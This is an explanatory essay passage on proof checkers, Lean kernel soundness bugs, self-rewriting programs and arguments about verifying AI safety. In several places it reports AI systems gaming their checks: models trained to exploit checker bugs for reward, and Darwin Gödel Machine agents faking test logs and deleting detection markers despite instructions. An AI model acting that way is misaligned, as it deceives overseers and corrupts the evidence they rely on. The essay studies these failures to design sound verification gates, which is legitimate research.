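A program that lists every theorem using the faulty kernel would eventually print every sentence of the language, including both "P is safe" and "P is not safe". Acceptance by that version of Lean is therefore no evidence that a statement is true, unless one also knows something about where the proof came from. Correct proofs are still correct, and acceptance by a corrected checker would again be evidence. Until proofs are rechecked, proof-carrying code loses its main benefit, because the receiver again has to trust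 the producer.

### Training a model to get proofs accepted

AI companies use reinforcement learning to train models to write proofs. The model tries to prove a statement, the checker accepts or rejects the attempt, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. So a text that exploits a bug in the checker gets the same reward as a real proof.

On hard problems, an exploit can be much shorter than a real proof. Suppose a bug gives a proof of False in 200 lines. Every statement then has an accepted text of little more than 200 lines, whereas a hard theorem may need 200,000 lines of real proof, and a false statement has no real proof. A search for the shortest accepted text would find real proofs of easy theorems and the exploit for everything else. A model might take a long time to discover the first exploit, but training would then reinforce it quickly because it would work on every problem.

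When Lean users discussed this possibility in 2022, one called it a "weird scenario". In December 2025, Rute (2025) warned that an AI might exploit "a true soundness bug in Lean" to make a wrong proof look right, though such tricks had been rare until then.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, bets $256 that within a year someone will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that experts need at least 48 hours to see through. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined it. Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that a model trained to get past both Lean and a company's monitoring systems could probably fool many people too.

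Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, bets against this. He also expects models to find more bugs and to cheat, but he thinks exploits are brittle. For example, anyone who wrote out the bad definition from Kumar's file as ordinary source code would get an error before the definition reached the kernel. Reviewers could run this test automatically on every definition in a proof. Max acknowledges that everyone who reviewed Kumar's proof could find the trick, and that Claude could too.

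Thomas's argument is persuasive for proofs of famous conjectures, which attract experts. Few experts would examine a routine proof about one company's software, so its users would depend almost entirely on the checker.

### Other bugs found in 2026

People using AI found several similar bugs that year. In March, Claude helped find seven bugs in Rocq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. The table lists the ones in Lean, based on the release notes of Lean (2026) and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

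| Date (2026) | Found by | Where the bug was | What protected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | kernel | checking the proof in a separate process |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI | kernel | an up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | kernel: stored results of comparisons | nanoda |
| 21 August | Selsam, with the same models | kernel: test for whether an expression is a statement | probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
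| 21 August | Selsam, with the same models | runtime: memory management | checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |
| September | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | compiled code for cutting up strings | looking at the list of axioms |

The dates for the first five are those of the corrected versions. Lean (2026) attributes Selsam's three discoveries to deliberate adversarial testing, but Max thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found some of them while cheating in training.

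Selsam's bug was in Lean's memory management, not its logic. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object and reuses the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make it overflow and Lean would reuse memory that was still in use. This was enough to get a proof of False past the kernel.

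The bug that Trail of Bits found was outside the kernel. For certain extreme inputs, the logical definition of a function that extracts part of a string gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean's native_decide command lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits used it to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from this false statement derived Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean lists the command's use as an extra axiom, so anyone who accepts only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

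This safeguard is less useful for software. GasStationManager pointed out that people who want guarantees about running programs have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel (Rute and GasStationManager, 2025).

### Why Lean rejects some correct proofs

The textbook proof checker, which always stops, only compares lines with patterns. Lean's kernel must also calculate whether two expressions are equal. For instance, if a proof constructs a list of length 2 + 2 and the theorem requires a list of length 4, the kernel computes that 2 + 2 is 4 and accepts the list.

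Mario Carneiro, who studied Lean's logic in his thesis, distinguishes two versions of this equality in *What is the subject reduction debate?* (Rute, 2022). The ideal version is undecidable. The version that Lean approximately implements is decidable, but it isn't transitive, so the kernel may accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c.

One of his examples involves an assumption h that some process comes to an end. Let h⁺ be the same assumption with the first step of the process written out, and let f be a function that returns 1 once it can read one step. Then:

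- Lean accepts f(h) = f(h⁺), because it treats all proofs of the same statement as equal.
- Lean accepts f(h⁺) = 1 by calculation.
- Lean rejects f(h) = 1, because h shows no step for f to read.

Under the ideal rules, the checker could write out as many steps as it needed. A different function could use each step to run a Turing machine a little further, and return 1 exactly when the machine halts. A program that decided ideal equality would therefore solve the halting problem.

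The kernel avoids the problem by not writing out the steps. It is therefore sound but incomplete as a checker of ideal proofs, like the deciders that may answer "unknown" about a Turing machine. This needn't make any theorem unprovable. In the example, Lean accepts a proof of f(h) = 1 if the user adds f(h⁺) = 1 as an intermediate step.

Even the decidable version sets no useful limit on checking time. Carneiro describes the worst case for systems like Lean as "the fastest growing computable function I know how to describe". Checking a proof in Metamath, a much simpler proof language, takes time proportional to the proof's length. Lean's kernel may run out of time or memory on a valid proof, and since August its default settings have blocked calculations with whole numbers that take up more than 128 MB.

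The lack of transitivity also caused one of the bugs that Selsam reported. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After accepting a = b and b = c, it put all three in one group and accepted a = c, even if it would have rejected that comparison at the start, so the result depended on the order of the comparisons. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, this could let a carefully constructed input produce a calculation rule that didn't match its own type, and an OpenAI agent turned the mismatch into two different proofs of False. The corrected kernel stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

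### What each defence leaves in the trusted base

Most of Lean is outside the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the programs that help users write proofs, however complicated, must translate their results into a small language that the kernel checks. If a bug in one of those programs produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it. But the kernel itself has to handle user-defined types and fast arithmetic. Kumar's exploit relied on the code for user-defined types. Older versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, had bugs that could also make the kernel give wrong results.

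Lean files can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes them, so a malicious file could tamper with the checker. To protect the kernel, Comparator processes the file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data that contains no programs. It then checks the proof in a separate process and compares the theorem with a statement from a trusted file. This defeats Hulin's exploit, which needs to run in the same process as the kernel. But Lean (2026) warns that Kumar's exploit worked even with Comparator, because the exported data still contained the bad definition. Users must still trust the sandbox, the file containing the statement, and the kernel.

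An independent checker helps if its bugs differ from those of the first checker. If two checkers each accepted 1 in 1,000 wrong proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 in a million would pass both. But an attacker doesn't choose wrong proofs at random, and Kumar's file got past two checkers by combining two unrelated bugs. Checkers may also share a bug. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted one of the proofs of False from OpenAI's models. In Kumar's case, Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

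Proving a checker correct can rule out such bugs without relying on luck. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs about parts of that checker, and the work exposed a soundness bug. But the proofs don't yet cover some parts, including user-defined types, which is how lean4lean could have Kumar's bug. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* describes a verified checker for Rocq's logic. That work revealed that the official checker rejected some valid proofs.

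A correctness proof for a checker has its own trusted base. Another proof checker has to check the proof. If the checked logic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof that the checker never accepts False must assume something that logic can't prove. The proof also usually covers only the checker's source code, so a verified checker that runs on Lean's compiler and runtime could still fail through a memory bug like the one Selsam reported.

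Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, maintains the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs competing checkers on the same tests. Breitner (2026) listed five checkers in February. By November the arena had more than a dozen, including one each in C#, Haskell and the typesetting language TeX. The tests include 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. A checker may accept or reject another 30, including Carneiro's example.

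According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean rejects all 97 invalid proofs but also rejects 7 valid ones. Rejecting a valid proof is inconvenient but safe. Passing every test doesn't show that a checker is sound, since the tests mostly cover mistakes somebody has thought of. Breitner wrote in February that the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda could all pass the arena's tests, and by the end of the summer people had found soundness bugs in all three.

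### Seventeen million lines that nobody can read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. The zeta function is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers.

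Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library, but no conventional proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the library at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that no human could digest that much. Alpöge says he hasn't mastered all the mathematics himself. Thomas worries most about a small exploit in a very large proof, and one could go unnoticed in a proof this large.

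The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement that they checked an inert export of the proof with several programs. Two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

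Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks. Con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds. Lean4lean initially stopped on five files because they exceeded its limit on calculation steps, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The official kernel accepted every file, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that a second run of that kernel, on the complete export, was still in progress on 22 November.

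This is far stronger evidence than Kumar's file had. An exploit would have had to get past the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, and two other checkers with soundness proofs. Dozens of people compiled the library on their own computers, so a faulty machine can't explain the result.

The statement was also much easier to check than the Signal specifications. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, so neither he nor Claude could have chosen an easier one. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also tested whether the theorem implies other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would help reveal a mistake in the definition.

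The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has begun explaining the methods in a draft for other mathematicians.

The theorem also means that Joseph Shunia's 120-state Turing machine, which halts only if the hypothesis is false, runs forever.

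## Programs that rewrite themselves only after a proof

The proofs described so far concern programs that don't change. If an AI system can edit its own code, a proof about the current version may not hold after an edit. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

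A Gödel machine interacts with an environment and receives rewards in the form of numbers. Its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then until the end of its lifetime. The initial software has two parts that share the processor. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, chooses the machine's actions. A proof searcher looks for proofs in a formal theory whose axioms describe

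- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- the initial contents of the memory, including the text of the solver and the searcher;
- the environment, with probabilities where its reactions are uncertain;
- the rewards, the costs and the utility function;
- arithmetic and probability theory.

The searcher uses a version of Levin's search to run programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "add axiom number n" or "apply rule k to lines m and n", so they can't add an incorrect step. One unusual instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds a theorem stating its contents, so the programs don't have to derive them from the initial state.

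A proof-writing program can also propose new software for the machine. The machine switches to it only after proving a target theorem of the form

utility of switching at time t > utility of keeping the present software at time t.

If time t has not yet passed, the machine switches to the new software at t. This software may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. For example, the machine might prove that a subroutine of the searcher could run twice as fast, and that this would save more time over the machine's lifetime than the change takes.

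### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber proved that if the theory is consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. The search continues while the machine keeps its present software, so the utility of keeping it already includes the benefit of any later rewrites. If a much better rewrite were coming soon, waiting would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false.

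This argument requires axioms that are true of the actual hardware and environment, which is far harder to establish than consistency. A consistent theory can still have false axioms. Suppose one axiom is that pressing a lever always earns a reward, but somebody has disconnected the lever. The machine might prove that it should delete all its software except a loop that presses the lever, and it would then earn nothing.

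The theorem also does not show whether the utility function is a good one. If the function leaves out some kind of harm, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is optimal. The machine may even replace the utility function, provided the replacement scores higher under the old one.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adds an axiom system and a utility function to a self-improvement scheme for language models, which extends the guarantee to that scheme under the same conditions.

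### What the machine does before it finds a proof

The initial solver chooses the machine's actions until the searcher finds a target theorem. The design requires a proof only for rewrites, not for this solver, so the solver could do something dangerous in the first second.

The machine might never rewrite itself. A useful rewrite may have no proof in the theory, or its shortest proof may be too long to find within the machine's lifetime. The length of proofs has no computable limit, so in general the machine can't compute when to stop searching. Schmidhuber argues that this shouldn't worry us, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often test a change and adopt it without a proof, and later self-improving systems do the same.

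### Löb's theorem

Most rewrites would leave a proof searcher in place, so the new version could rewrite itself again. Schmidhuber points out that the target theorem covers these later changes, since it compares the total utility of switching with that of not switching. However, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the most natural way for the machine to prove the target theorem.

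Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, and write □A for "T proves A". Löb's theorem says:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves □A → A.
2. Add "not A" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves "not □A", which means that T does not prove A.
3. If T does not prove A, adding "not A" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
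4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent.
5. "Not A" therefore contradicts T, so T proves A.

Now take a program that performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to install a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The obvious argument for approving the successor is:

1. The successor will perform an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
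2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The program can establish step 1 by examining the successor's code. Step 2 has the form □A → A, where A is "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. If b enters the bad state immediately, T proves that b is unsafe. If T also proved step 2 for this b, it would prove that b is safe and would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't prove step 2 for every action.

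The program could still work out everything the successor will do and prove each action safe, but a successor is most useful when it finds actions that the program couldn't have found. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They use the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about successors that may be far more capable than the program doing the reasoning.

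### Tiling agents

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. They wanted to design "tiling" agents, programs that approve successors of the same design, which then approve their own successors, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus axioms that whatever Tₖ proves is true. A program that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because step 2 of the argument now follows from its axioms. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 successors, the series reaches T₀ and has to stop. Each version may also miss proofs that its predecessor could have found, even though the system is supposed to improve.

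Safety properties need less trust. A consistent theory with basic arithmetic never certifies an unsafe program, so each theory only has to prove that the next is consistent. Fallenstein found a series of theories that does this forever. Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom

if no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, Tₙ can prove the "if" part by checking finitely many numbers, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZF is consistent, so are all the theories in the series.

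The theories still get weaker at every step, though the sequence never ends. None of them proves that ZF is consistent, so no version can prove that its successors will always be able to approve the next version.

This trick doesn't extend to goals such as "press the button at some point". For these, each version would need a guarantee that its successor's theorems about the button are true, not just that the successor's theory is consistent. An endless series of theories can provide this guarantee, but each version can then prove that its successor will get the button pressed, so every version leaves the job to the next and none ever presses it. This is called the procrastination paradox.

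Another proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets every version use the same theory but prove a weaker claim. The theory has a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and for every formula φ it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

A program performs an action only if it can prove that no bad state will occur in the next κ steps. Suppose it spends one harmless step installing a successor with the same rule. The successor will act only on a proof that covers κ steps, and the axiom turns this into a guarantee for κ − 1 steps. Together with the installation step, that makes κ steps, so the program can approve the successor. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.)

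The drawback is that no version ever proves that a bad state will never occur. People outside the system can prove this, because the axioms hold whatever number κ stands for. The programs can't use that argument because it relies on their own theory being sound.

### Checking each version from outside

Löb's theorem is an obstacle when a program must approve actions based on proofs it hasn't seen. It doesn't apply if the system works like proof-carrying code. The current version must then supply a proof that the new version meets a fixed specification, and the new version takes over only if a fixed checker outside the system accepts the proof.

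Each proof is about one program, whose text the checker has. No step assumes that whatever T proves is true. Only the people who set up the checker have to trust T. The new version may contain any kind of proof searcher, because that version's proposals will also have to pass the checker.

The specification has to cover the moment when one version replaces another. Suppose a counter must never reach 7. Version A starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, while version B starts at 0 and adds 3. Both are safe on their own, but if B takes over when the counter is at 4, the next state is 7. Engineers can prevent this by requiring every version to preserve the same invariant. If the invariant is that the counter stays even, the checker will reject B but accept a version that adds 4.

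A program can even replace its checker with a faster one if it first proves that the old checker would accept every text the new one accepts. This is a statement about two programs, so T doesn't have to prove that its own theorems are true. But if the new checker uses a stronger theory, people have to decide whether to trust that theory.

A program that rewrites itself only after a proof will reject some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject every other change. A gate that rejects any change without a proof can still be sound.

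*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites programs to make them faster. The agent proves in Lean that each rewrite matches a reference version, which serves as a fixed specification. It made one program, which finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list, more than 4,000 times as fast. A failed proof doesn't show whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is incomplete, so the agent may change either.

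*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies the idea to successive releases of a larger system. Every release must preserve the same safety invariants, and new invariants come with deliberately broken models to show that the checker can reject them. Only a model of the system is machine-checked, so the real code could differ from it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. The language model doesn't change, but the agent can rewrite the program around it. Each round has four steps:

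1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have it read the logs of its own test results and propose an improvement.
3. Have it make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, which a Gödel machine's target theorem would normally rule out. This helped, because the best agent's line of descent included two drops in performance. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. When they used the original agent to make all the changes, progress soon slowed.

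After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on the SWE-bench benchmark, the best agents had better editing tools and could make several attempts at a task and choose among them. Some of the gains carried over to other language models and to a benchmark that the agents hadn't been selected on:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
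| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

These gains are averages over programming tasks, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks may not measure safety. They ran the system in a sandbox with time limits and found no evidence of malicious behavior.

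Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent cheated by writing a fake log of passing unit tests that it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent went on as if its changes had passed. The researchers next asked the system to reduce this kind of fabrication and scored it with a function that checked for special markers in the agent's output. In some cases the system got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to. The researchers caught this by reading the archive's record of changes.

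The marker case shows why the agent must not be able to edit the checker. An agent that can edit what the test measures can pass without meeting the specification, much as an exploit in Lean's kernel can be accepted without being a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let the agent edit the procedure for making changes as well. Any guarantee for such a system would have to come from another part that the agent can't edit.

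*EvoUndo* (2026) examines whether a system's changes to itself stay verifiably reversible. Reversibility would help after a bad change, though restoring the old code doesn't undo what the agent did before then.

### Statistical guarantees

Tests can provide a guarantee if the rules for accepting a change allow for chance. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability that a system will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. Suppose the limit is 5%. The k-th candidate then has to pass a test that a useless change would pass with probability at most

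0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The allowed probability of a mistake is 2.5% for the first candidate, about 0.8% for the second and 0.4% for the third. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many candidates there are, so the chance of even one mistake is at most 5%.

The strict test uses many tasks. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough to detect an improvement of a given size. For a 90% chance of detecting a gain of two percentage points, the formula gives about 59,000 tasks for the first candidate and 126,000 for the hundredth. For a gain of ten points, about 2,400 tasks are enough for the first candidate. In a simulation with 40 rounds, a system that skipped the strict test and accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs.

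The TRUST method in Gao, Qi and Cui's *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a less strict criterion. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, so it can accept more changes. For each candidate, TRUST keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the candidate does better than the current version on a task and falls when it does worse. It accepts the candidate when the score reaches a threshold set in advance. If the candidate is unacceptably worse, the chance that its score ever reaches 40, for example, is at most 1 in 40.

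In tests on question answering and programming, an average of 45.59% of the changes accepted by a simple "higher score wins" rule were inferior. TRUST reduced this to 2.78% and achieved higher final scores than earlier statistical methods.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much the system benefits from seeing the same test tasks again in later rounds. TRUST corrects for this benefit, but users have to choose the size of the correction. They can also set a tolerance for small losses, but these losses can add up. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 50 accepted changes could each lose 0.9 points, for a total of 45 points, without any of them counting as harmful.

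Both methods need a part that the system can't edit, which Wu and colleagues call the "protected verification layer". It includes the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much of the error limit the system has used. Any change to this layer needs a separate justification.

Both methods also certify only an average score. A change could raise the average and still cause a disaster once in a million runs, and a few thousand test tasks would almost certainly miss it. The score may also be a poor measure of what people want. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

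Engineers could require a proof that each new version preserves the safety invariant and a statistical test showing that it does its job better. A mistake in the statistical test would then make the system less useful but could not break the invariant.

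## Theorems said to show that AI safety cannot be verified

A gate that requires proofs can be sound even though no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change. Several recent papers use similar impossibility theorems to argue that nobody can certify an advanced AI system as safe. Their main theorems concern verifiers that must handle every system, and usually imply little about any particular system. Three of the papers also draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from what they prove.

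### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. What a program computes is its output for each input, or no output if it runs forever. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers "never outputs a password" but not "has fewer than 100 lines", which concerns the program's text.

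The proof turns a decision procedure for the property into one for halting. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and choose any program G that has it. For a machine M, build a new program that first runs M and, if M halts, does whatever G would do with the input. If M halts, the new program computes the same thing as G and has the property. If M runs forever, so does the new program, and it lacks the property. Deciding the property would therefore decide whether M halts. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

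Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't identify any program whose safety nobody can prove. Some programs are obviously safe. For example, a program that prints 0 for every input never outputs a password.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more concrete version of the argument. For any supposed verifier, someone could write an AI model that runs the verifier on the model's own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The paper adds that real computers are finite, but that verifying one would take a much bigger computer, which would need an even bigger one to verify it. This is true of checking every state, but a proof can be far smaller than the system it covers. A counter with a million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, yet the invariant "the counter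 is even" takes only a few steps to check.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where "tractable" means that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

The first half combines two known results. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, and Rice's theorem applies to any architecture that can simulate every Turing machine. So a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable, assuming P ≠ NP in the ReLU case. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

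The second half is about testing, where a tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs. For any finite set of inputs, some safe system and some unsafe system give the same outputs on all of them. The verifier must treat both alike, so it either certifies the unsafe system or rejects the safe one.

This is correct for someone who can only send inputs and see the outputs, such as a customer using a model over the internet. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. Such a verifier can read the weights, which can differ between two networks that agree on every tested input.

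Agarwal's own example shows the difference. Each system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ ≤ 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so Agarwal concludes that a verifier can't tell them apart unless it tests an input there. But a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05 without testing any inputs, and this verifier is sound, complete and fast.

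Even a verifier that can't read θ can use the specification to select the test x = 0.05, where the output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. If it certifies the systems that output 1, the only aligned system it misses is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal calculates that a verifier with n tests must wrongly reject the aligned systems in some interval of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)), but that calculation sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the tests are fixed.

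Reading the weights may not help enough for large ReLU networks, because deciding whether one has a violation is NP-complete, which is the first half of the argument again. Agarwal says that the second half would still hold if P = NP, but it would not hold for verifiers that read weights. A program could then decide in polynomial time whether a ReLU network has a violation, even though the network has infinitely many possible inputs. A proof of the second half for such verifiers would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

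Agarwal's conclusion still holds if P ≠ NP, because the first half is enough to establish it. But a certificate for one network requires only soundness. Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network that has two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method that passes upper and lower bounds through each layer certified a box covering 49% of this region, but not one covering 64%. The method fell short because its bounds were loose, although Agarwal presents the shortfall as the gap that the theorem guarantees. The 32 units divide the input plane with 32 straight lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so a complete verifier could settle the whole region by solving at most 529 small linear problems.

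Agarwal's practical advice doesn't depend on the second half. The advice is that anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three properties they have given up, which inputs the claim covers and what it leaves out.

### Chaitin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of any given length can be output by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

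Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a sound formal theory can prove statements of the form "K(x) > n" only up to some limit on n. Suppose that a theory proves such a statement for n = 1,000,000. We can write a program that lists the theory's theorems until it finds one of the form "K(x) > 1,000,000", and then prints that x. If the part that lists theorems takes 10,000 bits, the whole program takes about 10,020, since writing down the number 1,000,000 adds only about 20 bits. This program would print a text that supposedly has no program shorter than a million bits, so the theory would have proved something false. Nearly all long texts have a complexity above the limit, but the theory can't prove this of any particular text.

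Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to AI. Here x is a record of one interaction: the input, the AI system's output and a policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for large enough n, a sound theory proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is true, but it doesn't depend on the policy. A proof of the combined statement would include a proof that K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem already rules out. By the same argument, no sound theory proves "2 + 2 = 4 and K(x) > n" for large n, but that casts no doubt on 2 + 2 = 4.

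Hasan then concludes that no theory can certify all the compliant interactions above a given complexity. This conclusion leaves out "K(x) > n" and doesn't follow. Suppose that a car's policy is to drive no faster than 50 km/h, and that x contains a million bits of noisy camera data and the output "30 km/h". The theory can't prove that x is complex, but it can prove that 30 ≤ 50. Whenever a program can check compliance, a theory with basic arithmetic can prove compliance for each compliant interaction by tracing the program's run. Hasan's examples include minimum stopping distances, which a program can check.

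Hasan's conclusion does hold for policies whose compliant cases no program can list. For example, the policy might require an AI system to output a program that runs forever. Any sound theory then misses infinitely many compliant cases. If it missed only finitely many, a program could list every compliant case by adding those to the cases the theory proves. But this follows from Turing's theorem, and complexity isn't what makes a case unprovable. It is easy to prove that a long program full of random data runs forever if its first instruction is to repeat that instruction.

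Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each interaction, as in proof-carrying code. This is sensible for policies that a program can check. But if the conclusion about complex interactions were right, some of those interactions would have no proof in the theory to attach.

### Trust as an extra axiom

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

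- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- Some group of people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Suppose that the system, A, judges whether programs halt on every input. The proof builds a program G, which takes as input another program P and a record of A's run on P. G works as follows:

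1. If the record is incorrect, or doesn't end with A's verdict that P always halts, stop.
2. Otherwise, run P on the same input that G received, and output something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only after A has correctly judged that P always halts. People who trust A can therefore conclude that G always halts, but A can never give that verdict. If it did, we could run G on its own text and the record of the verdict, and G would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible.

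Without trusting A, people can prove only that if A is accurate, then G always halts. A computer could prove that too. To conclude that G always halts, people have to assume that A is accurate, which gives them an extra axiom, like adding to a theory the axiom that the theory is consistent. If A is inaccurate, their conclusion about G may be false.

Developers could build a new system that also assumes A is accurate, and it could answer the question about G. But the same method could then be used to build a new program from that system, which the system couldn't judge. The argument also applies to people. If a program could reproduce everything a person would conclude, one could build a program like G that the person couldn't judge correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't claiming that human reasoning is superior in general. Löb's theorem places a related limit on programs that try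 to rely on the soundness of their own theory.

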